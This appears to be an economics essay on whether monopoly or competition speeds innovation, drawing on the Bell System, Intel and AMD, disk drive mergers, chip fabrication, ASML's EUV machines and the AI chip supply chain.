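For decades AT&T did not let customers attach equipment it had not supplied. Its operating companies connected only telephones made by Western Electric, and they also bought their own equipment from Western Electric. An outside inventor with a better telephone therefore had almost nobody to sell it to.

Suppose a new telephone would cost $4 million to develop and earn $10 million if every household could use it. If the inventor can reach only the 15 percent of the local network outside the Bell System, the telephone would earn $1.5 million, so the inventor drops the idea. AT&T could cause this without buying the inventor's company or owning a patent. In Shapiro's terms, the market was not contestable, because a better product could not win customers.

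Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) explain in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* why AT&T could gain by using its local networks to protect its equipment and long-distance profits, even though it was a regulated company. Regulators held down local telephone rates but controlled the other two businesses less tightly. They add that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) should have been able to prevent AT&T from doing so, so the strength of the motive is open to debate.

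The FCC opened the network a little. In 1968 it ruled that customers could connect the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone system. AT&T then made outside equipment more expensive by requiring customers to rent a protective connector for it. In 1971 regulators also made AT&T connect MCI, a company that carried long-distance calls by microwave, to its local networks.

### The answering machine that AT&T held back

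By early 1935 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine in his office that answered the telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. According to *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation*, in Communications of the ACM, AT&T soon ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark later found company memos explaining that managers feared people would use the telephone less if they might be recorded. Businessmen might worry that a recording would undermine a written contract, and by one estimate about two-thirds of calls were indecent or ethically dubious.

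This account is credible because it rests on AT&T's own documents. Gizmodo quotes Clark as writing that the company also "actively discouraged" other firms from developing magnetic recording. But retellings, including Watzinger and Schnitzer's, generally rely on Clark's research, so they don't confirm one another. Some also exaggerate how new the technology was. In a 1978 letter reproduced in Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2*, Hickman recalled that Bell Labs had given him an existing recorder, the Telegraphone, to work on. It recorded on piano wire moving at about six feet per second. Hickman switched to flat tape, which cut the speed to about nine inches per second.

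German engineers also developed tape recording in the 1930s, and American companies adopted their technology after the war. Machines that recorded messages with phonograph technology had been sold in the United States since the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to large firms with private telephone systems. Magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953, almost two decades after Hickman's machine. AT&T's secrecy therefore delayed the spread of magnetic answering machines in the United States much more than it delayed frontier progress worldwide.

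The replacement effect was unusually strong here because AT&T expected the machine to reduce demand for its main service. If there had been several telephone companies, one might have offered the machine to win customers from the others.

AT&T missed some opportunities unintentionally. In the 1960s the engineer Paul Baran spent years trying to interest the company in packet switching, the method the internet now uses to split messages into small blocks that travel separately. AT&T's engineers thought the idea was preposterous. In an industry with several networks, an inventor rejected by one company can try another.

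Schnitzer and Watzinger also point out that Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, although Bell Labs had developed much of the technology. The delay is weaker evidence against AT&T, because the FCC spent more than a decade deciding how to allocate radio frequencies for mobile phones.

### The free patents of 1956

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied for AT&T, and the case ended in 1956 with a consent decree that kept AT&T intact. The decree barred AT&T from businesses other than telecommunications and required it to license its existing patents without charge. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all those in force in the United States, and 58 percent of them were mainly useful outside the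 telephone industry.

Economists value this episode as a natural experiment because it changed one thing while leaving most others alone. Other firms gained free use of Bell's inventions, but AT&T still controlled the telephone network.

Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on invention by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Companies had to cite any Bell patent they built on, even when the licence was free. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same year, technology class and number of earlier citations. The two groups received citations at similar rates until 1954, and in 1955 the Bell patents began to receive more.

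The rise came before the decree because AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954, and the likely terms were known by 1955. AT&T evidently expected the decree too. In 1955 it began delaying its pending patents, since it could still charge royalties on any issued after the cut-off date.

Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more often than they would have without the decree. The average patent went from about one such citation every nine years to one every seven and a half. Citations from young, small firms and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, AT&T offered lower royalties to companies that had patents to trade, and small firms usually had few. Citations from four large electrical companies that already had patent agreements with AT&T did not rise, which suggests that free access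 caused the increase among other companies.

Almost none of the increase was in telephone equipment. A manufacturer could now copy Bell's designs, but the operating companies still wouldn't buy or connect its telephones. A witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market for the product. Bell kept patenting in the field, so telephone technology had not run out of promising ideas. The comparison assumes that free patents would otherwise have helped every industry about equally. Nobody can check that assumption, but the result agrees with what manufacturers said at the time.

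The decree does not seem to have discouraged Bell's own research much. Bell built on its earlier patents slightly less often, but the increase at other companies was larger. Bell's total patenting stayed a little below what the growth of similar companies would predict, and more of it was in telecommunications. A firm that depended on licence fees might have cut back much more, but AT&T's money came from telephone bills, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents.

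Watzinger and colleagues also found about 25 percent more patents in technical areas where Bell had to license at least one patent than in similar areas where it did not. This is a less reliable estimate of the decree's effect because the increase began in 1953, soon after Bell started licensing the transistor.

### Teaching rivals to make transistors

Bell licensed the transistor while the government was still suing AT&T. In April 1952, more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors work and how to make them, which included a visit to Western Electric's factory. Over 30 companies then paid $25,000 each for a licence, as an advance on royalties. Bell also published the course material in books.

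Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, compared the transistor patents with similar patents from other companies. After licensing began, other inventors cited the transistor patents about 135 percent more often than expected from the comparison patents. An earlier estimate by Watzinger and colleagues, which used a broader set of patents, was 52 percent, so the increase is clearer than its size. Nagler and colleagues could match only 72 patents, and few other inventions are comparable to the transistor. They also could not tell whether the licences led to new inventions or sped up ones that would have come anyway.

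Companies that attended the courses increased their citations to several times the normal level. But other companies accounted for two-thirds of the total increase, so the books and patents were evidently enough for many inventors. Citations did not jump again when royalties ended in 1956. Access to a licence on standard terms seems to have mattered more than its price, at least once the royalty had fallen to 2 percent. Here too, Nagler and colleagues found no increase in fields closely related to telephone equipment.

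Bell had its own reasons to share transistor technology. Managers did not want to draw attention to AT&T's market power during the lawsuit, and some engineers hoped to learn from other firms' improvements. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on the 1952 course, and Sony used its licence to build a pocket radio. Bell also kept inventing, and in 1959 two of its researchers built the type of transistor that now dominates computer chips.

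### The breakup of 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of keeping rivals' equipment and long-distance services off its local networks. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies in 1984. These "Baby Bells" had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. AT&T kept Western Electric, its long-distance business and Bell Labs, although some Bell Labs researchers moved to Bellcore, a new laboratory that the Baby Bells owned jointly.

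Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment in the United States rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 technology groups in which Bell had earned at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit with 6,144 neighbouring groups in which it had earned fewer. Patenting by American inventors had followed similar paths in both sets from 1970 until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, it was 19 percent higher in Bell's groups than expected from the comparison groups, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. The increase amounted to about 1,065 extra patents a year.

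Companies unrelated to Bell drove the increase. About half of it came from firms that already held patents in the same area of technology, and 37 percent came from firms that had never patented before. Lack of access to customers had apparently held back many capable rivals. Inventors also patented in about 7 percent more technical subgroups and cited Bell's patents less often. They were trying a wider range of approaches, which improves the odds of success, as separate drug programmes do.

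The biggest doubt about the 19 percent estimate is whether something else raised telecommunications patenting at the same time. A federal patent court created in 1982 may have encouraged companies to patent more of what they invented. But telecommunications companies outside the Bell System also increased their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales, so they were not just filing more patents. Without software and data patents, the estimated increase is still 16 percent.

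The breakup may have caused only part of the 19 percent rise, because optical fibre and digital switching were also changing telephone networks around the world. Foreign inventors took out more American patents in Bell's fields, perhaps because they could now sell to American telephone companies, but a worldwide boom in telephone technology would also have increased their patenting. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, though, which makes coincidence less likely.

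### Whether the breakup destroyed basic research

When the Bell System was broken up, many people feared that Bell Labs would not survive without money from local telephone bills. To estimate how much the system would have patented had it stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched its patenting up to 1981. Compared with this average, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent. But a similar comparison found that they filed about 16 more patents a year in the most cited tenth of their field, where the earlier average was 42.5 a year.

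But patents are a poor measure of basic research. Before the breakup, fewer than one in ten of Bell's patents were in the most cited tenth, so Bell Labs looked ordinary by this measure despite its reputation. That reputation rested partly on work that patents capture badly, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information.

Watzinger and Schnitzer also count four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards (the highest honour in computer science) for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a laboratory can keep winning prizes for years after it stops hiring people to do that kind of research. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui published the experiment behind one of the Nobel Prizes in 1982, before the breakup took effect. Arthur Ashkin and Steven Chu did prize-winning work there after the breakup, but both had joined when AT&T was still a monopoly.

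The budget is better evidence for the early years. Watzinger and Schnitzer quote a 1989 *Fortune* article reporting that AT&T's annual research spending had grown from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, an increase of almost a fifth after inflation. About 10 percent of the Labs' budget still went to basic research, and the president of Bell Labs thought ideas were reaching products about 30 percent faster. He had an interest in presenting the laboratory as healthy, but the spending figures make an immediate collapse very unlikely.

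Basic research at Bell Labs survived the first years after the 1984 breakup but declined over the longer run. AT&T spun off most of the laboratory in 1996 as part of Lucent, an equipment maker that nearly collapsed a few years later. By 2008 the laboratory's new owner was giving up basic physics research. The breakup probably contributed, because telephone users no longer paid for research with no deadline. But IBM also cut back its basic research in the 1990s without being broken up.

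### Producing inventions and letting others use them

Bell Labs was very good at producing inventions, but the Bell System was much worse at letting others build on them, especially in telephones, where it controlled the customers as well as the patents. Frontier progress needs both invention and follow-on work, because a discovery usually matters most for the improvements it leads to.

Suppose a monopoly's laboratory makes 10 important discoveries a year, and its own engineers turn each into two improvements. In an open industry, weaker laboratories make only six discoveries, but many firms work on each one and together produce five improvements from it. The monopoly produces 20 improvements a year and the open industry 30. The monopoly would need 15 discoveries a year to keep up, even though it would look well ahead if we counted only discoveries.

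Patent counts favour opening the telecommunications market. After 1984, the increase in patents from other companies was about ten times the decrease in patents from Bell's successors. But we can't tell from patent counts whether the industry also lost an invention as important as the transistor, which could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The evidence against the monopoly is therefore strong for improvements over a decade or so, but much weaker for rare discoveries that take longer.

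Patent licences were enough to spur invention in industries where Bell did not sell anything, but in telephone equipment they did little until inventors could also reach customers. Patenting by other firms rose after the 1984 settlement, even though the settlement loosened Bell's licensing obligations. According to a 1983 trade article, *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, Bell Labs would no longer have to license technology unrelated to the local companies' business.

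The monopoly may deserve less credit for the transistor's success because AT&T offered licences to anyone while the government was trying to break it up. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the 1949 lawsuit one of the most important developments for the independent chip industry. Without the threat of a breakup, AT&T might have kept the transistor mostly for itself, as it had kept Hickman's recorder.

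## Semiconductors: dominant chip designers and the rising cost of chip factories

Intel, which Moore co-founded, came to dominate the market for the main processors in personal computers. Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and a smaller rival, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), sold about 95 percent of them. Intel sold its chips outright and earned nothing more from them after the sale, whereas AT&T had kept collecting rent on old telephones. Intel therefore had a reason to improve its chips even without a rival.

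### Competing with chips already sold

A processor is a durable good, so its seller competes with the units it has already sold. Suppose people would pay $50 for each 20 percent gain in speed, but would also pay $50 to avoid the trouble of replacing a computer. Nobody would pay anything for a chip 20 percent faster than the one they own. A chip four such gains faster, or about twice as fast, would be worth $150 to them. A monopolist that stopped improving its chip would sell almost nothing once everybody owned one.

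Arrow's monopolist earns the same profit every year without inventing anything, so the profit from a new product mostly replaces profit it already had. For a seller of durable goods, the old profit runs out as buyers come to own the product, which weakens this replacement effect. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that durability also limits what a monopolist can charge, because buyers who expect a lower price later will wait for it.

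Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated how these forces affected Intel and AMD. They used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on processor speeds, prices, sales, production costs and research spending, along with household surveys of which processors people already owned. They measured progress with speed tests rather than patents. Speed doubled about every seven quarters. By 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements.

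In the model, each person decides every quarter whether to buy an Intel chip, buy an AMD chip or keep the old one. The choice depends on speed, price, brand and how much better or cheaper chips are likely to become. Selling a chip today takes a customer out of the market for several years, so the companies charge more than they would if they cared only about this quarter's profit.

Each company also sets a research budget every quarter, and its research either makes its chip 20 percent faster or fails. When Intel is at the frontier, its estimated chance of success is *x* / (*x* + 1,000), where *x* is its quarterly research spending in millions of dollars. Spending $1 billion gives a 50 percent chance, and $3 billion gives 75 percent. A company that is behind succeeds more easily because it can learn from the leader. Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other, so neither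 got very far ahead.

Goettler and Gordon chose the model's seven main parameters so that its simulations resembled the real industry on 15 measures, such as average prices and how often each company's chips improved. The estimates imply that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip than for an equally fast AMD chip. Without this strong brand preference, the model could not explain why AMD's market share never passed 22 percent, even when its chips were faster. AMD got nearly twice as much as Intel out of each research dollar, which is how it kept up on about a quarter of Intel's research budget.

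### What would have happened without AMD

They then changed the market and ran the model. The last row of the table describes a planner who maximises the combined benefit to buyers and producers.

| Market | Chance that the best chip improves in a quarter | Average price | Industry research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 | $0.83 billion |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 | $1.67 billion |
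| Two identical Intels | 50.1% | $147 | $0.65 billion |
| Planner | 86.9% | $44 | $6.67 billion |

Without AMD, chip quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster. Over ten years, that amounts to one extra 20 percent improvement, so a monopoly would have needed about five months less to reach the speed the two rivals reached in a decade. Intel would innovate more because it could charge more for each upgrade. Two identical firms would compete so hard on price that neither would gain much from a better chip.

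Consumers would still have been worse off under monopoly, because prices would have been about 50 percent higher. Even after counting the benefit of faster chips, they would have lost $12 billion a year. The total loss equals the benefit of about one year's progress. Industry profits would have risen by more than consumers lost, so the combined total would have been 1 percent higher under monopoly. Progress under either market structure is much slower than the planner's pace, and that shortfall is about ten times the gap between monopoly and duopoly.

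Goettler and Gordon also simulated shutting AMD out of part of the market, to represent deals in which Intel rewarded computer makers for buying only its chips. Innovation peaked at 4.8 percent above its actual rate, when AMD was locked out of half the market. Consumers did best when it was locked out of 40 percent, and the paper's December 2011 draft reports that they still gained at half. The gains were small. Margins rose steadily as AMD lost access to customers, which made better chips more profitable. But Intel charges the same price everywhere in the model, so competition for the remaining customers still kept that price below the monopoly level.

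### When competition wins instead

The result depends on features of the processor market that other markets may lack. If many more people were buying their first computer, a monopolist could rely on sales to them and would have less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade. Two rivals would still have to outdo each other, so a duopoly would innovate more than a monopolist if the market grew fast enough.

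Competition also advances the frontier faster when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Each company then gains more from taking the lead, and when the companies are level, the frontier advances if either succeeds. Computer buyers' estimated preferences between 1993 and 2004 were far from this extreme.

The pace of innovation also depends on how easily companies can copy each other. Two identical companies innovate fastest when the laggard can learn from the leader 30 to 40 percent as easily as Intel and AMD did. At that level, the duopoly improves its chips at most 11 percent faster than the monopoly. Easier copying makes a lead worth less, but if copying is impossible, the laggard eventually gives up and the leader slows down.

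The finding that competition from AMD slowed innovation also reverses if the model leaves durability out of the companies' pricing. When Goettler and Gordon had the companies ignore the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's demand, the duopoly innovated 2 percent faster than the monopoly.

The 2011 finding stands, although a summary of a later paper appears to contradict it. The summary, on Gordon's website, says that AMD substantially increased Intel's pace of innovation. The published abstract of that paper, Goettler and Gordon (2014), *Competition and Product Innovation in Dynamic Oligopoly*, does not include this claim. It describes a general model in which companies enter and leave the market, and innovation first rises and then falls as their products become closer substitutes. When products are nearly identical, the best one takes almost every sale, so companies that are behind stop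 trying.

That finding still deserves some caution. AMD competed throughout the period, so the data contain no monopoly to check the model against. The model also fails a formal statistical test, as simple models of complicated markets usually do, and it puts AMD's average price at $123 when the actual average was $100. With errors of that size, a 4.2 percent difference is best read as "about the same". The comparison also assumes that AMD never existed and that Intel developed one product, so it does not describe a merger.

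The result for locking AMD out is also weak because the model does not let AMD leave the market or run short of factories. Eizenberg, Pechy and Sovinsky (2017), in *The Dynamics of Technology Adoption and Vertical Restraints*, studied the effects of Intel's payments to computer makers between 2002 and 2009. One agreement capped AMD's share of Hewlett-Packard's business computers at 5 percent, and Dell used no AMD chips for years. A computer maker used fewer AMD chips when Intel restricted it, and also when Intel restricted other computer makers.

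The likely reason is that a computer maker needs a supplier that can deliver large quantities for years. If AMD could not sell to the biggest customers, it would have less money for factories and research, and other buyers would have reason to doubt it as a supplier. AMD's share rose from about 10 to 20 percent as Intel loosened its terms, then fell back. In 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle AMD's claims. Keeping a rival out of half the market to promote innovation would therefore risk losing the rival altogether, and with it the benefit to consumers.

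### Intel's lead and how it lost it

Events after 2004 came close to the missing experiment. AMD fell behind, gave up its own factories in 2009 and by 2017 sold fewer than 1 percent of server processors. Intel had planned to introduce its next manufacturing process, called 10-nanometre, in 2016, but did not make chips with it in large quantities until 2019. Its mainstream desktop processors stayed on the previous process from 2015 to 2021.

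Meanwhile Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, overtook Intel in manufacturing. AMD moved its best designs to TSMC in 2019. By November 2026, AMD had 35.5 percent of server processors (Lilly 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*). Intel's share of all processors of this type had fallen below 70 percent for the first time since 1995 (Martin 2026, *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*).

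AMD's return in 2017 probably did more to lower the price of good processors than to advance the frontier. Intel had sold an eight-core desktop chip since 2014, for about $1,000, but for about a decade its mainstream desktop chips had at most four processing cores. AMD released an eight-core chip in March 2017, and Intel's mainstream chips went to six cores that October and eight the next year. This is some evidence that dominance had made Intel complacent, but chips take years to design, so Intel must have begun work on the six-core chip before AMD's went on sale.

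The manufacturing delay is harder to blame on weak competition. Intel's research spending rose from about $10.6 billion in 2013 to $13.5 billion in 2018. Its engineers had tried to shrink the chip's features unusually far in one step, using older equipment that had to print the finest layers several times. A company under more pressure might have chosen a safer plan, or an even bolder one. There is no way to test what Intel would have done against a stronger AMD, and one company's failed plan can't show how monopolies usually behave.

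The episode does expose a risk that Goettler and Gordon's model leaves out. In the model, a monopolist fails to improve its chip in about 38 percent of quarters, and each quarter's outcome is independent of the last, so the odds of eight failures in a row are about one in 2,500. Real failures persist, because a company that has chosen the wrong approach may need years to find out and change course. TSMC kept advancing the frontier when Intel got stuck, but everyone would have had to wait for Intel if it had been the only company able to make advanced chips.

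### How few disk-drive makers are too few

Hard disk drives are also durable, but their makers have much less of Intel's incentive to improve their products so that customers upgrade. People replace a computer to get a faster processor or run new software, and rarely to get a better disk drive. Profits from existing drives therefore weigh more heavily against introducing new ones. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that established makers introduced new kinds of drive later than newcomers did, even though they could innovate at lower cost. Reluctance to undercut their own older products explained at least 51 percent of the gap.

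Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, examined how a dozen hard disk drive makers became three. Mergers are rare, and firms choose them based partly on what they expect rivals to do next, so the paper uses a model in which the firms' own decisions change the number of firms. Each month, at most one company, chosen at random, decides whether to close down, pay to become more efficient, offer to buy a rival or carry on as before.

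In the model, a merged company starts at the efficiency level of its more efficient partner and then gains a random amount, averaging one level. If a company at level 5 buys one at level 3, it can expect to reach level 6. The gain represents what the two engineering teams can do together. The model estimates the costs of each decision from how often companies made it. If they rarely merged even though merging looked very profitable, merging must have been expensive. Because the industry is in decline, the model assumes an end date and works backwards from it to find each company's best choice.

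Igami and Uetake explain in LSE Business Review that the incentive to innovate rises steeply between one and three firms, then flattens out once more than four or five compete. At that point, another weak rival hardly matters to a strong company, and a weak company expects to quit anyway. They call this shape a plateau, in contrast to the inverted U. Mergers therefore become seriously harmful when they take an industry from three firms to two.

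In a 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake recommended blocking mergers once five firms remained, but in the published paper they find the usual limit of three about right. In every version, they find that the choice between three and six matters little and that allowing a duopoly or monopoly does far more damage. American officials took a similar approach in high-technology industries between 1996 and 2011, blocking none of the mergers that would have cut five firms to four, a third of those from four to three, and all of those from three to two.

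In the model, lenient merger rules lead companies to invest more early on because they expect to sell themselves later at a good price. But this gain is smaller than the later loss from having fewer competitors. Strict rules have a limited effect because officials can't stop weak companies from failing. In Igami and Uetake's 2019 slides, blocking every merger once six firms remain, rather than three, raises the average number of firms only from 6.2 to 6.5.

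The "innovations" Igami and Uetake count are steps in each company's production efficiency, which are not quite frontier progress. They treat the growth in how much data a disk can hold as a fixed trend that mergers don't affect. Allowing a monopoly cuts the number of efficiency steps by about 7 percent but lowers the average efficiency of the best company by less than 1 percent, so most of the lost steps would evidently have been laggards catching up. The study is good evidence that mergers leaving one or two firms weaken competition, but much weaker evidence that they slow improvement in the best disks.

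Bennato and colleagues studied three deals in 2011 and 2012 that cut the number of hard disk drive makers from five to three. They estimated what each remaining company would have done without the deals. Compared with those estimates, research spending was higher and patents were fewer. Seagate and Toshiba released more new models, while Western Digital released fewer.

Bennato and colleagues suggest that the mergers ended duplicate and defensive patenting, and that Western Digital did worse because competition authorities made it keep Hitachi's disk business, which it had bought, separate for years. Both explanations are plausible, but with only three companies there is no way to rule out others. Disk capacity grew more slowly in the 2010s than before, but the mergers are only one possible cause. Engineers were also approaching the point where heat can erase very small magnetic regions,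 and many buyers were switching to flash memory.

### Why so few companies make the most advanced chips

Chip manufacturing has consolidated even more than the disk drive industry, mostly without mergers. Around 2001, roughly two dozen companies could make chips with the most advanced process. By 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still developing the most advanced processes, and China's SMIC was some years behind.

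Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. A leading factory cost a few billion dollars in 2000 and around $20 billion by the early 2020s. Most of the money goes to machines, and the factory stays at the frontier for only a few years.

Suppose a $20 billion factory can process 600,000 silicon wafers a year and must recover its cost in five years. That cost comes to about $6,700 per wafer if the factory runs full and about $16,700 if the owner can fill only 40 percent of it. A small manufacturer can't make up the difference through better engineering, and the difference grows with each new generation.

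Companies therefore left the frontier one at a time. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would stop developing its own advanced processes for digital chips. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories. GlobalFoundries stopped developing more advanced processes in 2018, as did UMC of Taiwan. These companies left because they could not sell enough chips to pay for staying at the frontier. Many of them still make older kinds of chip profitably, which suggests that nobody drove them out of business.

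The best reason to think that rising costs caused the consolidation is the order of events. Factory costs had been rising for decades while there were still many manufacturers, and each company that dropped out did so after deciding not to pay for the next generation.

TSMC, founded in 1987, made it easier for companies to stop manufacturing their own chips. Because it makes chips for hundreds of designers, it can fill factories that none of them could fill alone. A small team with a good design no longer needs its own factory. Chip design became more open to new companies as manufacturing became more concentrated, and AMD's recovery depended on both changes.

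Chip technology has kept advancing with three manufacturers at the frontier, though more slowly. TSMC began large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre in late 2025, so the gap between generations grew from two years to about three. Each generation was also harder than the last, and there is no good way to separate the effect of this from that of consolidation.

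Having a few manufacturers is still valuable as insurance. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of a failure like Intel's in any generation, the chance that all fail at once is 20 percent with one manufacturer, 4 percent with two, and 0.8 percent with three.

Rebuilding a lost competitor is slow. Intel spent about five years trying to rival TSMC before it signed an unnamed company as the first outside customer for its newest process, 18A (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). It had also cancelled factories in three countries and then run out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). When a factory costs billions and takes years to build, a company can lose badly by overestimating or underestimating demand.

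### One supplier of the most advanced machines

The three leading manufacturers all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print their finest patterns. These lithography machines shine light through a patterned mask, or reflect it off one, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature they can print is roughly *k* × λ / *NA*, where λ is the light's wavelength, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process.

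With *k* at 0.3, the best machines using deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35, print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an *NA* of 0.33, print features of about 12 nanometres. Without EUV, manufacturers have to print one layer in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Intel used this method for its delayed 10-nanometre process.

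Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography began as shared research. Hiroo Kinoshita at the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images in the mid-1980s, and Bell Labs and American national laboratories followed. After the US government cut funding for the work in the 1990s, Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium in 1997 and paid three national laboratories about $250 million to continue it. No single chipmaker would have captured enough of the benefit to pay for work this basic, so the rivals shared the cost while they went on competing in chips.

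The consortium needed a company to build the machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan were then among the leading makers of lithography equipment, but the US government objected to giving them American research, though it let ASML join. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the main American lithography company in the consortium. The government's decision and the merger both reduced the number of potential EUV machine makers before anyone knew whether EUV would work.

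Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography almost didn't work. EUV light does not pass through air or glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors. To produce the light, a laser hits about 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second. Early light sources were so weak that the machines could process only a few wafers an hour. Chipmakers had hoped to use EUV by the mid-2000s, but Samsung did not begin large-scale production with it until 2018, and TSMC did not until 2019.

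By 2012 ASML needed more money to develop the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that its customers needed. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to pay €3.85 billion for 23 percent of ASML's shares and to put €1.38 billion into its research. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the machine's light source. The power of the source rose from tens of watts at most to about 250 watts by 2017, enough to process 125 wafers an hour. The merger seems to have worked as defenders of vertical mergers would predict, because ASML could direct money and engineers to the part that was delaying the machine.

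Japan had its own EUV research consortium, and Nikon and Canon both built prototypes, but the two companies gave up before ASML succeeded. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research, and customers buy only about 50 of the machines a year. If a single supplier earned €60 million on each machine, or €3 billion a year, it would recover €6 billion in two years. If two suppliers split the orders and price competition cut the margin to €20 million a machine, each would earn €500 million a year and need twelve years to recover the same amount, so a second company would be unlikely to start.

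The evidence therefore suggests that concentrating the work in one supplier sped up EUV, or at least did not slow it. During the hard years, ASML had no secure EUV business to protect. It was working towards a monopoly, which is the situation in which Schumpeter expected large rewards to help. Its customers also shared the cost and could threaten to keep using the older machines. The main doubt concerns the early choice to keep out Nikon and Canon, because nobody can know whether one of them would have solved the light source sooner with American research and the same customers behind them.

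Now that ASML's monopoly is established, its incentive to improve its machines comes from having to beat the ones it has already sold, as Intel's would without AMD. Its newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture (NA) to 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature they can print to about 7 nanometres, and each costs roughly €350 million. The first went to Intel at the end of 2023. TSMC has said it can make its next generations of chips without them by getting more out of the EUV machines it already owns.

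## Consolidating the supply of AI chips

TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips that companies outside China design, and it uses ASML's machines to make them, so parts of the AI chip industry are already close to a monopoly. Further consolidation could slow AI progress if the surviving supplier sold fewer chips or improved them more slowly. The size of the effect would depend on which stage of production consolidated and on who got the chips.

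### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running a model. Companies such as Nvidia design these chips but own no factories, and TSMC prints the circuits on silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to supply data to the processor without delaying it. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which mounts the processor and the memory close together on one base.

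Rival designers therefore depend on the same suppliers. TSMC makes Google's Ironwood chip on its 3-nanometre process and packages it, according to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*. Nvidia and AMD also use TSMC. The main exception is Huawei. US rules keep it out of TSMC's factories, so it relies on SMIC, which can't buy ASML's EUV machines.

More companies compete in designing AI chips than in fabricating them. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much AI compute each designer has sold, measuring each chip by its theoretical operations per second relative to Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. By its estimates, Nvidia's share of all AI compute sold fell from 100 percent in early 2022 to 65 percent at the end of 2025, while Google's reached 18 percent.

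Much of that fall comes from how Epoch AI collects its data. The estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so Nvidia's share started at 100 percent. In the first quarter of 2024, the first with data for all five, Nvidia supplied about 62 percent of the new compute and Google 13 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent and Google 22 percent, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Nvidia has roughly held its share for two years, and Google has gained share mostly from smaller designers.

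Those late-2025 shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,800, far above the 1,800 at which American officials call a market highly concentrated. If Nvidia bought AMD, the index would rise by about 650 points.

Google's chip business has grown fast since then. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips and supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. But the whole market was growing too, and if it kept to its recent trend, the industry shipped about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter, so Google's share was still a little over a fifth.

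Google used to keep its chips for itself and its cloud customers. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell them to outside companies and that Anthropic wanted at least a million. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal that October. In 2026 Broadcom disclosed in a securities filing that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of Google chip capacity from 2027, provided that Anthropic's business keeps doing well (Particle.news, *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*). That is two and a half times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, as estimated in an internal OpenAI memo.

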